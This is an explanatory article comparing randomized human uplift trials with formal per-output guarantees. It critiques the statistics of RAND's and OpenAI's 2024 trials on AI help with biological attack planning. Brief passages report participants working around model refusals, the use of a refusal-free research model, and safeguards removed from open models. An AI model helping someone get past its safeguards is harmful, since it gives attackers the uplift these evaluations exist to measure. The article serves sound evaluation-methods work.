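# What randomized human uplift trials measure compared with a formal output property

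## Basic ideas about uplift, trials and specifications

A human uplift trial is an experiment that randomly gives some people access to an AI system and compares their results with those of people without it. A formal output property is a condition that each output of a system either meets or fails, stated precisely enough that someone could check whether an output meets it, or prove that every output will. Both come up in arguments about whether a language model (a program that writes text in reply to a prompt) is safe to release, mostly when people worry that it could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

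For a harmful task X, a randomized uplift trial might support the claim "people with the model did no better at X on average". A formal guarantee would read "no output of this model helps anyone do X". The trial's claim is about the mean result of one group of people over some hours or weeks, whereas the guarantee covers everything the model could ever write and everyone who might read it. One person who gains from one answer is enough to refute the guarantee, but may barely change the trial's average. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes whether a model ever emits dangerous content from whether it increases the harm its users can do. The paper calls for safety research to move toward the second question, because tests of outputs alone rarely measure what a motivated person could already do with a search engine.

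### Randomization and the average effect

Uplift is the change in what people achieve that access to an AI system causes, relative to a stated baseline. The baseline is whatever the comparison group may use, usually the internet without AI. The difficulty is showing that access caused the change. For example, if students choose whether to sit an exam with a chatbot, those who do may be keener or weaker than the rest, and a gap in pass rates would mix the effect of the chatbot with the differences between the students.

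The standard approach assigns two results to every student. S(1) is the student's result with the chatbot and S(0) is the result without it, where 1 means a pass and 0 a fail. The effect on that student is S(1) − S(0). Statisticians call S(1) and S(0) potential outcomes. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of running uplift studies. Their paper, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, describes this framework as the shared basis of randomized trials in every field that uses them.

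Only one of the two results ever happens. A student who sits the exam with the chatbot has no result for that same sitting without it, and a second attempt would not supply one, since by then the student has seen the questions. Four invented students show what goes missing:

| Student | S(1), with chatbot | S(0), without | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chloe | 1 | 0 | +1 |
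| Dev | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A trial can estimate the bottom right-hand cell, the average effect, which is the mean of S(1) − S(0) over a population. Random assignment makes this possible. If a coin toss decides who gets the chatbot, the assignment doesn't depend on how able or keen a student is. The results of the students who get the chatbot are then a fair sample of everyone's S(1), and the other students' results are a fair sample of everyone's S(0). Subtracting the pass rate without the chatbot from the pass rate with it gives an estimate of the average effect. No experiment can fill in the last column student by student, because it never records both results for the same student.

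The average effect doesn't show how the chatbot affected each student. Here it is zero, although the chatbot helped Chloe pass and caused Dev to fail. If both groups pass at a rate of 50%, the data fit a chatbot that changes nobody's result, but they also fit one that causes half the students to pass who would otherwise have failed and the other half to fail who would otherwise have passed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that an average can be near zero even when some subgroups have large gains or losses. The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed the AI Security Institute, reported that models could sometimes coach users better than web search could, but were also wrong often enough that they might make a novice less capable.

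A randomized trial also depends on keeping the chatbot the same throughout and keeping the control group from using AI. Paskov and colleagues note that developers may update a model, or change its safety filters, halfway through a study. Control patients in a drug trial usually cannot buy the drug themselves, but *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, points out that control participants in an AI trial can open a commercial AI tool after hours. If they use one, their results drift toward those of the group with access, and the trial will tend to understate the uplift when the AI helps.

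The effect of offering people an AI system can also differ from the effect of using it. Suppose half of the students offered the chatbot never open it, and the offer alone has no effect on them. The average effect of the offer is then half the average effect among those who do use the chatbot. A researcher studying what happens when a company releases a product may care about the effect of the offer, while someone worried about a determined attacker will care more about the effect among users. Trial designers therefore fix the estimand, the exact quantity they want to estimate, before they collect any data. *Principles and Guidelines* lists the parts of an estimand as the population, the treatment, the comparison condition, the outcome, and any variables on which the estimate depends.

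### P-values, intervals and power

Suppose 200 students sit the exam, 100 in each group, and 60 pass with the chatbot and 50 pass without it. The estimated average effect is 10 percentage points. Chance alone could produce a gap like that, and statisticians use three ideas to describe how much chance matters.

A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the chatbot made no difference. In this example it is about 0.15. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so they would report no significant difference here.

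A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a procedure that would capture the true effect in 95% of many repeated trials. Here it runs from about −4 to +24 points. The interval is more informative than the finding of "no significant difference" because it shows that the data are also compatible with a chatbot that raises the pass rate by 20 points.

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the chatbot truly raises the pass rate from 50% to 60%, a trial with 100 students in each group has only about a 30% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

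Vaccaro and colleagues argue that, for misuse, overlooking a model that pushes a malicious person past a catastrophic threshold is worse than a false alarm, and they recommend 95% power for the smallest effect that would matter for safety. In the exam example, that requires about 640 students in each group. Actual trials tend to be much smaller. Across the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, the median sample was 110 people, and only three studies had more than 1,000. An exam trial that split 110 students evenly would have just under 20% power to detect the same 10-point effect. The real studies measure other things, often on finer scales than pass or fail, so this figure does not apply to them directly, but it illustrates how little a null result from a sample of that size can rule out.

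Claiming that an effect is absent, or too small to matter, requires a different test. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests for this reason. In an equivalence test, the researcher first sets a margin, say 5 points either way, and concludes that the effect is negligible only if the interval around the estimate, usually a 90% interval, falls entirely within that margin. With 100 students in each group, the exam trial could not pass such a test even if both groups had exactly 50 passes, because the 90% interval would still extend about 12 points in each direction.

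*Principles and Guidelines* sets the cut-off for new causal claims at a p-value of 0.005, ten times stricter than the convention, out of concern that false positives in a young field set bad precedents. This is reasonable for a claim that AI improves some skill, but it makes a claim of safety less reliable, because at any given sample size a stricter cut-off makes a real uplift easier to miss.

The size of the uplift also depends on the scale used to measure it. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer a ratio, U, which divides performance with AI by performance without it. If a chatbot raises an exam pass rate from 50% to 60%, U is 1.2 and the difference is 10 points. If it raises the success rate on a very hard task from 1% to 5%, U is 5 and the difference is only 4 points. The exam therefore shows the larger uplift as a difference, while the hard task shows a much larger uplift as a ratio. The ratio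 looks like the better guide for dangerous tasks at which almost everybody fails, but U is infinite when nobody succeeds without AI. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a flag for a new capability. However, zero successes in a sample do not show that the true rate is zero. If none of 50 unaided people succeed, the result is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

### Specifications, and checking versus proving

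A specification states precisely what property a system must have, so that someone can check the system against it. An output property φ(x,o) is a condition that a prompt x and an output o together either meet or fail. For example, in a program that sorts lists of numbers, the prompt x is a list, the output o is another list, and φ(x,o) holds when o is in ascending order and contains exactly the numbers in x.

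It is easy to check that φ holds for one input and its output, such as the list 3, 1, 2 and the output 1, 2, 3. But that check covers only that pair. Even after a million successful checks, the program could still give a wrong output for a list that hasn't been checked.

A proof covers all possible outputs at once by reasoning from how the system works. Its conclusion has the form "for every prompt x, and every output o that the system can produce from x, φ(x,o) holds". Suppose a program sorts numbers by taking them one at a time and putting each into its correct place in the list built so far. The list starts empty, and an empty list is in order. If the list so far is in order, putting the next number in its correct place keeps it in order and loses nothing. The list is therefore in order after every step, which proves without running the program that the output is in order for a list of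 any length.

A proof covers only the specification as written, which may omit something important. If φ lost its second half and required only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returned an empty list would meet it, so the proof would be valid even though the program was useless. A specification for "No output of this model helps anyone do X" could fail in the same way, because "helps" depends on the reader as well as the text, and expressing it as a condition on x and o is itself difficult.

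Testing every prompt cannot replace proof for a language model, because there are far too many prompts. Such models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. One weaker option is to draw prompts at random and check the outputs. After 3,000 checks without a failure, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. This holds only for prompts drawn in the same way, and people trying to misuse a model do not pick their prompts at random. Another weaker option is to put a checker between the model and the user that releases an output only if φ holds. If the checker is correct, every released output meets φ, and no proof about the model itself is needed. This works when a program can decide φ from x and o.

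A per-output guarantee is a proved claim that every output meets a specification, either with certainty or up to a stated probability of failure. Most safety tests that developers run on outputs fall well short of this. Benchmarks score a model on a fixed set of questions, and in red-teaming, testers try to provoke harmful outputs. Both methods can find violations but can't show that none remain.

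### How organizations define uplift

"Uplift" has no settled definition, and what a trial result can show depends on the definition used. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls the concept poorly defined and therefore hard to measure, and recommends recording success at several points along a task instead of treating uplift as a single yes-or-no outcome.

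According to *Principles and Guidelines*, the American research institute RAND used "uplift" broadly in its *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), to mean any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.) A student who does better in an exam because of access to AI would count. A RAND-led paper by Paskov and colleagues a year later refers to a shift in performance relative to a counterfactual, which could be a fall. A footnote in that paper calls "uplift" a misnomer because not all such studies find an improvement.

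In 2024, the AI Safety Institute defined uplift more narrowly, as how bad actors might use advanced AI to carry out harmful tasks in real life, compared with a baseline of existing tools such as internet search.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also uses the word mainly for weapons risks, though *Principles and Guidelines* found no methodological definition in the company's 2025 documents. Anthropic's later system cards, the safety documents published with its models, discuss uplift for different groups of people. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, it discussed the uplift of threat actors who would otherwise lack the ability to develop such weapons. A trial that recruits novices is relevant to the second statement but provides little evidence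 about the first.

OpenAI's use of the term "uplift" has changed. *Principles and Guidelines* reports that in 2024 the company rarely used the term, and applied it to improvements from one model version to the next, with no human performance involved. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, applies it to people and organizations, as in "minor uplift" to experts. For its middle tier of biological and chemical risk, the framework instead uses "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, measured against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

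The 2021 date makes a large difference to the measured uplift. Suppose 40% of students pass an exam with 2021 tools, 55% pass with today's free chatbots, and 60% pass with a new model. The new model's uplift is 20 points against the fixed 2021 baseline and 5 points against today's chatbots. Both figures are correct, but the first includes everything AI has contributed since 2021 and the second only what the new model adds. If the baseline moves with each release, a long series of small additions could look harmless at every step.

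### Five questions for every case

*Principles and Guidelines* offers a template for a well-scoped trial result, which states the estimated change, with its confidence interval, that assignment to a given kind of AI access caused in a given outcome, for a given population, compared with a given alternative, over a given period. The corresponding formal guarantee states that, under given assumptions, every output of a given system meets φ for every prompt in a given set. Readers can identify the parts of either statement by asking five questions.

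| Question | "People with the model did no better at X on average" | "No output of this model helps anyone do X" |
|---|---|---|
| What is the unit? | A person, or a team | A prompt and an output |
| What is the baseline? | What the comparison group may use | Unstated, though "helps" requires one |
| What outcome is recorded? | Task success, or a score that stands in for it | Whether φ(x,o) holds |
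| Over whom or what does the claim range? | The average over a population, with one version of the model | Every prompt, every output and every reader |
| What error is allowed? | A chance of false alarm and a chance of missing a real effect | None, or a stated probability of failure |

Uplift trials can measure different outcomes. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) summarizes an Anthropic trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days drafting a plan, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric. This gives a plan-quality score, which is an expert rating of a written plan that nobody tries to carry out. End-to-end task success requires a participant to complete the whole task, and a person can do well on one outcome and badly on the other.

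## RAND's 2024 trial and its scores for attack plans

In RAND's 2024 trial, described by Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, teams of researchers played non-state attackers planning a biological attack. Some teams had a language model and some did not, and experts scored how feasible each team's written plan was. Students had used chatbots to plan an attack in an exercise the year before, but Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that the exercise did not compare the chatbots with what people can find on the internet.

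### Fifteen teams and four scenarios

RAND formed 15 teams of three, which it called cells, from 27 of its own researchers and 18 from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. For the main comparison, it randomly assigned 12 cells to four scenarios, each with a different attacker: a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilize a region, and a private military company. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet, one had the internet and a large language model that RAND called LLM A, and one had the internet and a second model, LLM B. Both models dated from summer 2023. RAND withheld their names so that readers would not draw conclusions about particular products.

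The cells had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan. RAND suggested that each main cell include a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience, and someone with experience of language models.

Members of two of the other three cells had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. Members of the third knew language models very well but had no background in biology or operations. RAND added this cell because the main cells were struggling to get useful help from the models. All three cells worked on the third scenario with a model, so there was no internet-only cell with similar skills to compare them with.

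### How eight experts scored a plan

Four biology experts rated each plan's biological feasibility, and four security experts rated its operational feasibility. They used a 9-point scale, from 1 (completely unworkable) to 9 (flawless and fully achievable). RAND labelled scores of 1 to 3 "untenable", 4 to 6 "problematic" and 7 to 9 "satisfactory".

The experts scored the plans using a Delphi method. Each expert submitted separate initial scores before a two-day meeting. At the meeting, the expert who had given a plan the lowest score explained it first, followed by the expert with the highest score, and the others added anything new. Everyone then gave a final score. Two of the eight experts came from RAND and two from Gryphon, which had also supplied the team members. Mouton and colleagues do not say whether the experts knew which plans had involved a model. In a later Amazon trial of attack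 planning, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) hid each plan's group from the experts who graded it.

RAND combined the biological and operational ratings into a viability score by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan rated 3.75 for biology and 2.75 for operations has a viability score of √(3.75 × 2.75) = 3.21. RAND chose the geometric mean because an attack needs both parts to work. A plan rated 5 and 1 has the same ordinary average as a plan rated 3 and 3, but RAND considered the second more worrying, and its geometric mean is 3.0, compared with 2.2 for the first.

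The geometric mean doesn't fully solve the problem, because the scale starts at 1, not 0. A plan with unworkable biology and flawless operations would score √(1 × 9) = 3, the same as a plan rated 3 on both. The choice of mean barely affected the main result, though. An ordinary average would also have given a difference of −0.22 between plans written with and without a model.

### Scores with and without a model

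The 12 main cells received these viability scores:

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Mean | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight plans written with a model averaged 3.30, and the four written without one averaged 3.52, so the estimated average effect of access was −0.22 points (p = 0.64). Cells with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only cells (p = 0.87), and cells with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25). None of these differences is statistically significant. No plan reached the satisfactory range.

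Within the combined score, plans written with a model scored 0.75 points lower on biology but 0.31 points higher on operations. The largest gain was for LLM A on operations, at 0.88 points (p = 0.14). These differences are not statistically significant either, and Mouton and colleagues found no conclusive evidence in the chat logs that LLM A had caused the gain.

The logs and interviews suggest some reasons the models helped so little. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the internet. LLM B was more willing to answer, but it gave useful material in small pieces, and the cells had to check its answers. Users' impressions did not reliably match their scores. The cell using LLM B in the first scenario said it was getting the information it needed, but its plan scored lowest of the 12.

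Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was in a cell mattered more than whether it had an LLM. In the third scenario, three cells used LLM B. The cell with operational experience scored 1.25, the main cell 3.24, and the cell of language-model experts 5.24, the highest score in the trial.

This conclusion is plausible but rests on very few cells. The cell of language-model experts started and finished late, and only four experts rated its plan, without the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar drop would have put this plan below the 5.11 that a main cell achieved with LLM A. Judging by the logs, the cell's success also seems to have come mainly from careful reading of academic literature, not from the model. Jeff Kaufman suggested two explanations for the high score in a comment on Lizka's Effective Altruism Forum post *RAND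 report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism* (2024). People who are good at getting around a model's safeguards may also be good at thinking of ways to cause harm, or the score may be due to chance.

The results of the two cells with operational experience cannot show whether a model helps people who know little biology. These cells scored 2.12 and 1.25, among the three lowest scores in the trial, but they might have scored even lower without a model.

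### Why "no significant difference" is not "no uplift"

RAND reported a t-value of −0.49 for the main comparison. A t-value is the measured difference divided by its standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate. Dividing the 0.22-point difference by 0.49 gives a standard error of about 0.45 points.

The margin of error for a 95% confidence interval is the standard error times a multiplier that depends on the degrees of freedom. There are 10 degrees of freedom here, because the analysis estimates two group averages from 12 plans. The multiplier is 2.23, and 2.23 × 0.45 is about 1.0. The interval is therefore −0.22 ± 1.0, or about −1.2 to +0.8 points.

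Given these data, the models could have made plans more than a point worse, or they could have raised the average plan from 3.5 to 4.3, from the edge of "untenable" into "problematic". The uncertainty is larger for each model separately, and the interval for LLM A extends nearly 2 points either side of its estimate. Comparing cells only within their own scenario, to allow for some scenarios being harder, doesn't help, because with just four scenarios the interval still runs from about −1.4 to +1.0.

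The same standard error determines how large an uplift the trial could detect. A measured difference had to exceed about 1.0 points to be statistically significant. If access to a model truly added 1.0 points, the measured difference would fall below that cut-off by chance about half the time. The true uplift would have to be about 1.4 points for an 80% chance of detection, and about 1.8 points for the 95% power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend for misuse. If the true uplift were 0.8 points, the trial would fail to detect it nearly two times in three.

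Mouton and colleagues write that their sample could detect a change of about 1.0 points. That figure matches the cut-off for significance, so the trial would detect a true change of that size only about half the time. They also estimate that a sample ten times larger could detect a difference of 0.22, which seems too optimistic. With 120 cells, the standard error would fall to about 0.14, so a difference of 0.22 would be about 1.5 standard errors from zero, and significance requires about two. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would take roughly 390 cells, or nearly 1,200 people.

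With only four cells in the internet-only comparison group, a single plan can also change the result. The internet-only cell in the fourth scenario spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise, and Mouton and colleagues suspect that it underperformed. If its plan had scored 2 points higher, the internet-only average would have risen by half a point, more than twice the difference the trial measured.

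The absence of any satisfactory plan is also weaker evidence than it seems. None of the eight main cells with a model produced one, but if 30% of such cells would produce one, all eight would still fail about 6% of the time. For a catastrophic risk, the chance that an occasional team writes a workable plan may matter more than the average quality of the plans.

RAND's published conclusions vary in strength. In the abstract, Mouton and colleagues state that the models "did not measurably change the operational risk" of an attack, which describes only what the trial detected. Matthew Walsh (2024) quotes a stronger conclusion from the publication and its press release, that language models make a biological attack by such groups no more likely. *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats Is a Lesson* (2024), an article from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, quotes this stronger conclusion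 as evidence that experts had changed their minds about the risk.

Developers still make the same inference. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 10 novices planned a biological attack with Beam and 10 with another model, Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The developers concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The trial had too few people to support this, and because it compared two models with each other, it would have shown no difference if both had helped equally.

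### Judging single outputs by what is on the internet

Besides comparing plans, RAND reviewed all the chat logs for worrying answers. Mouton and colleagues call an output "unfortunate" if it is potentially problematic or inappropriate, and "harmful" if it could substantially increase the risk that a malicious person poses. They describe four unfortunate outputs, which dealt with choosing an agent, producing it, acquiring and delivering it, and evading restrictions on drones. They classified no output as harmful, because they judged that similar material was readily available online.

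Whether a model improves a plan is a separate question from whether its information is already online. A model that repeats only public facts can still produce uplift if it finds them faster or puts them together for someone who could not. Gupta and colleagues define the concern as a reduction in the time, skill or judgment needed to turn scattered information into a coherent plan. Conversely, a model could reveal something that is not online to a team that does not know how to use it, and the plan's score would not change.

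Two other RAND researchers later came to a much more worrying conclusion from model outputs. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) held conversations with three models from 2024 about a laboratory stage of making a virus, and judged the instructions accurate enough to guide a motivated user. This doesn't contradict the 2024 trial, since the models were newer and the task was different. Their study also had no comparison group, so it doesn't measure uplift.

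### Walsh's critique and RAND's own caveats

Walsh argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND and OpenAI, which published its own trial in early 2024, had both overstated their results. RAND had tested whether people could write a plan and OpenAI whether they could find information, but both drew conclusions about the creation of biological threats. He also thought both trials had too few data points, and noted that the same differences might have been statistically significant with more participants. This is a reason for concern about OpenAI's trial, where the measured differences favored the model. RAND's measured difference was negative, so a larger trial with the same result would have shown that the models made plans worse.

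He also objected that a single number doesn't show why a plan failed. Two plans can both score 3 even if only one of them has a flaw that is easy to fix. In OpenAI's trial, a participant who missed an early step received no credit for correct later steps. Walsh pointed out that OpenAI used only one scenario, and that its results would have been statistically significant without a correction that critics had questioned. He considered RAND's four open-ended scenarios easier to generalize from, but more expensive to grade.

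RAND chose not to name its models. As Walsh observed, this makes the result harder to use, because nobody can relate it to what a particular model can do. It has also caused some confusion already, since Gupta and colleagues describe the trial in one passage as a test of GPT-4, which RAND never stated. RAND later ran a trial on cyberattacks, and its report, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), did name the models.

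Mouton and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits, including the small sample, the differences between cells and the restriction to planning. They suggest splitting the two feasibility ratings into finer ones. They add that the researchers in the cells may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers, and that the study did not test models without safeguards. Chris Leong raised this last point in the comments on Lizka's post, since people can remove the safeguards from an openly released model. Another commenter replied that the cell of language-model experts did not seem to get its score by bypassing safeguards, though this is evidence from only one cell.

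The RAND report's clearest caveat is that its results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". This is hard to reconcile with its key finding, stated as a fact about the models, that attack planning lies beyond their "capability frontier". The trial supports a narrower claim, that these cells gained no large advantage on average from these two models with their safeguards on.

### The five questions for this trial

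RAND made one claim about plans and another about outputs, and the five questions have different answers for each.

| Question | "Access to a model did not make plans more viable" | "No output was harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| What is the unit? | A cell of three people and its plan | One output in a chat log |
| What is the baseline? | Planning with the internet only | Information readily available online |
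| What outcome is recorded? | Viability, from 1 to 9 | Whether the output could substantially increase the risk |
| Over whom or what does the claim range? | The average over cells of researchers, in four scenarios, with two models of summer 2023 | The outputs that these cells happened to obtain |
| What error is allowed? | A 5% chance of a false alarm, with no target for power | None stated |

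## OpenAI's 2024 trial and its accuracy scores

In a trial that OpenAI published at the end of January 2024, people worked alone on five short research tasks, whereas RAND's teams each wrote a plan for a whole attack. Experts graded the answers against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. According to OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), people with GPT-4 scored somewhat higher on average, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Walsh reported that critics mainly objected to the statistical correction behind the finding that the differences were not significant.

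### Experts, students and five tasks

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. It randomly assigned half of each cohort to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4, which made four groups, or arms, of 25 people. The students given GPT-4 used the ordinary version, and the experts given it used a research-only version that answered dangerous questions without refusing.

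Gryphon Scientific wrote one task for each of five stages in creating a biological threat, which were ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Participants attempted all five tasks in a random order, so that practice would not favor any one of them. They had up to five hours, and 98 of the 100 finished in time. A task typically took 20 to 30 minutes. OpenAI warned the internet-only participants that any use of generative AI would disqualify them, and a proctor watched the experts' screens. AI use in the control group was therefore much less of a problem than in a trial that sends people home for weeks.

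OpenAI used five measures. Three were scores from 1 to 10 that graders gave to each answer:

- accuracy, for including all the key steps
- completeness, for including the practical details that those steps need
- innovation, for finding new approaches

The other two measures were the time taken and the participant's own rating of the task's difficulty. A biosecurity expert from Gryphon scored the answers, a second expert confirmed the scores, and OpenAI then checked them with an automated grader. The human graders did not know which answers came from people with GPT-4.

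Experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than experts without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. On completeness, experts gained 0.82 points and students gained 0.41. Innovation scores were low in every arm, and OpenAI found no sign that the model saved time or made the tasks feel easier.

The trial can't show that GPT-4 helps experts more than novices, because the two cohorts used different versions of the model. By one count, about 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts', and OpenAI observed that students spent a fair amount of time trying to get around refusals. The students were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had intended, so their results are a poor guide to what a typical undergraduate would gain.

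### The Bonferroni correction

OpenAI compared the arms with and without GPT-4 on five measures for each of five tasks in each of two cohorts, making 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect, each comparison would still have a 5% chance of producing a "significant" result by luck. Across 50 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false positive across a set of comparisons at about 5% by dividing the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. With 50 comparisons, a p-value has to fall below 0.05/50 = 0.001. OpenAI did not state how many comparisons it corrected for, so 50 is an inference from its description of the tests. No difference was significant after the correction.

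OpenAI added in a footnote that "this difference would be statistically significant" if it had assessed only total accuracy and so had not needed a correction. The footnote doesn't specify a cohort but presumably refers to the experts, whose gain was much larger.

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, called the footnote "extremely dubious" in an essay on the trial. He argued that the correction is meant for fishing expeditions, in which a researcher tries many unrelated comparisons and reports whichever one works. In his view, OpenAI's obvious question was whether the model makes people more accurate, and one test of total accuracy would have answered it. He compared the result to the reverse of p-hacking, which is running tests until a weak result looks significant. He thought OpenAI had made a significant result look weak, probably by accident.

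Marcus is right that total accuracy was the natural outcome to test. The correction is also stricter than necessary, because the comparisons were far from independent: the same people did all five tasks, and the same answers supplied several of the scores. But OpenAI's publication names no main outcome chosen in advance, and Marcus chose his after seeing the results. Someone who could pick among accuracy, completeness and speed, in either cohort, would have several chances to find a significant difference. Researchers usually avoid this problem by naming one main outcome before the trial begins and testing it without a correction. Marcus recommended doing so in a follow-up trial with more experts.

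He also pointed out that in all five tasks, more experts reached a high score with the model than without it, and compared this to five coin flips all coming up tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance. The argument is weaker than the comparison suggests because the five results are not independent. If the 25 experts who received the model happened to be slightly better biologists, they would tend to do better at every task.

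### What 25 people in each arm can detect

The correction matters so much because the arms were small. Effects on scores are often expressed in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. With n people in each arm, the smallest true effect that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting is approximately

(z + 0.84) × √(2/n)

standard deviations. Here z is how many standard errors above zero a result must be to count as significant, and 0.84 is the additional distance that gives 80% power. With 25 people in each arm, √(2/25) is about 0.28. OpenAI used one-sided tests, which look only for a gain. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, z is 1.64, and the smallest detectable effect is about 0.7 standard deviations. If OpenAI corrected for 50 comparisons, z rises to 3.09 and the smallest detectable effect to about 1.1.

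If, for example, scores on one task had a standard deviation of 2 points, GPT-4 would have had to raise the average score by about 2.2 points for the corrected test to detect the increase reliably. That is two and a half times the gain OpenAI measured among experts.

The trial's uncertainty also affects OpenAI's headline finding, that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift". If the footnote refers to the experts and the uncorrected p-value was only just below 0.05, the 95% confidence interval for their gain in accuracy runs from about −0.2 to +1.9 points. A smaller p-value would mean a narrower interval. "At most" is a claim about the top of that interval, but OpenAI seems to have based it on the middle estimate. Quartz, a business news site, went further and reported that GPT-4 "doesn't pose a risk" of helping people create biological threats.

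### The cost of a missed effect

OpenAI warned against relying on statistical significance. It had designed the trial as a tripwire, a test that should give warning when a model becomes dangerous. For such a test, OpenAI wrote, false negatives may do much more harm than false positives, and many standard methods aim mainly to prevent false positives. OpenAI still used one of those methods, the Bonferroni correction, which made the test less sensitive.

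The trade-off is easy to calculate for arms of 25 people:

| Chance of a false alarm in each comparison | Smallest effect detected with 80% power | Chance of detecting an effect of 0.7 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 standard deviations | 95% |
| 5% | 0.7 standard deviations | 80% |
| 0.1% (corrected for 50 comparisons) | 1.1 standard deviations | About 25% |

To reach the 95% power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, OpenAI would therefore have had to accept a 20% chance of a false alarm, even when testing for an effect as large as 0.7 standard deviations. That chance is tolerable if a false alarm leads to a second, larger trial. It would be harder to accept if each false alarm delayed a product by months.

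A larger sample would reduce both kinds of error. Detecting an effect of half a standard deviation with 95% power, after correcting for 50 comparisons, would take about 180 people in each arm, seven times as many as OpenAI had. Besides the cost, OpenAI had a safety reason to keep the trial small, because every participant learns something about making biological weapons and each repeat with a new model teaches another group.

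Developers still use the correction. Gupta and colleagues applied it in Amazon's trial of 527 participants and also required a gain to equal at least 10% of the scale. On OpenAI's scale of 1 to 10, that would be 0.9 points, so the experts' gain of 0.88 would have narrowly failed even without a correction. Setting a minimum size is useful because the developer must decide what would matter before seeing the results. But a gain in Amazon's trial had to meet both conditions on two tasks, writing a plan from scratch and revising an existing one, which makes a real gain easier to miss.

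### Eight out of ten

To judge whether the gains mattered in practice, OpenAI also counted how many people in each arm scored at least 8 for accuracy, which it treated as a level of increased concern. More people reached that score with GPT-4 on almost every task, but again no difference was statistically significant.

In principle, only a score of 10 meant that a participant had described the step successfully. OpenAI reasoned that scores close to 10 were also worrying, and it tried other cut-offs. A cut-off of 7 gave similar results to 8. Cut-offs of 9 and 10 were not very informative because very few people scored that high on any task except ideation.

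None of this connects a score of 8 to a level of risk. OpenAI had no data on how often people who score 8 could carry out the step, or how much less often people who score 6 could. It acknowledged not knowing how much additional access to information would be dangerous. Luca Righetti, who later worked on a laboratory trial of AI assistance, wrote in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* that the concern level of 8 was fairly arbitrary and depended heavily on who was judging. His criticism was not about the Bonferroni correction.

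A cut-off also discards information, as Marcus noted. A participant who improves from 7 to 8 counts as a new cause for concern, while one who improves from 2 to 7 isn't counted. It also leaves very small numbers to compare. In the formulation task, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the cut-off, compared with 1 of the 25 without it, which Marcus described as a fourfold increase in the chance of success. This alarming ratio is based on five people, and if the model made no difference, at least four of them would still be in the GPT-4 arm about 17% of the time.

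### Longer answers and unconnected tasks

Two participants who know equally much could receive different completeness scores, and a larger sample would not fix this. Participants with GPT-4 tended to write longer answers with more relevant details, and OpenAI suggested that this might reflect how people record what they find. A language model produces long text by default, which a participant can hand in, whereas someone who reads a web page may understand a detail and not write it down.

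The research-only model may have made this worse, since its answers were longer than ordinary GPT-4's. In one example, it listed 18 items and the ordinary model listed 10. Accuracy scores could suffer from the same bias, because they depend on whether the answer mentions every key step. Hiding the arms from the graders does not remove the bias, since they still see the extra details. OpenAI could have tested for it by giving everyone the same word limit, or by questioning participants about details they had left out.

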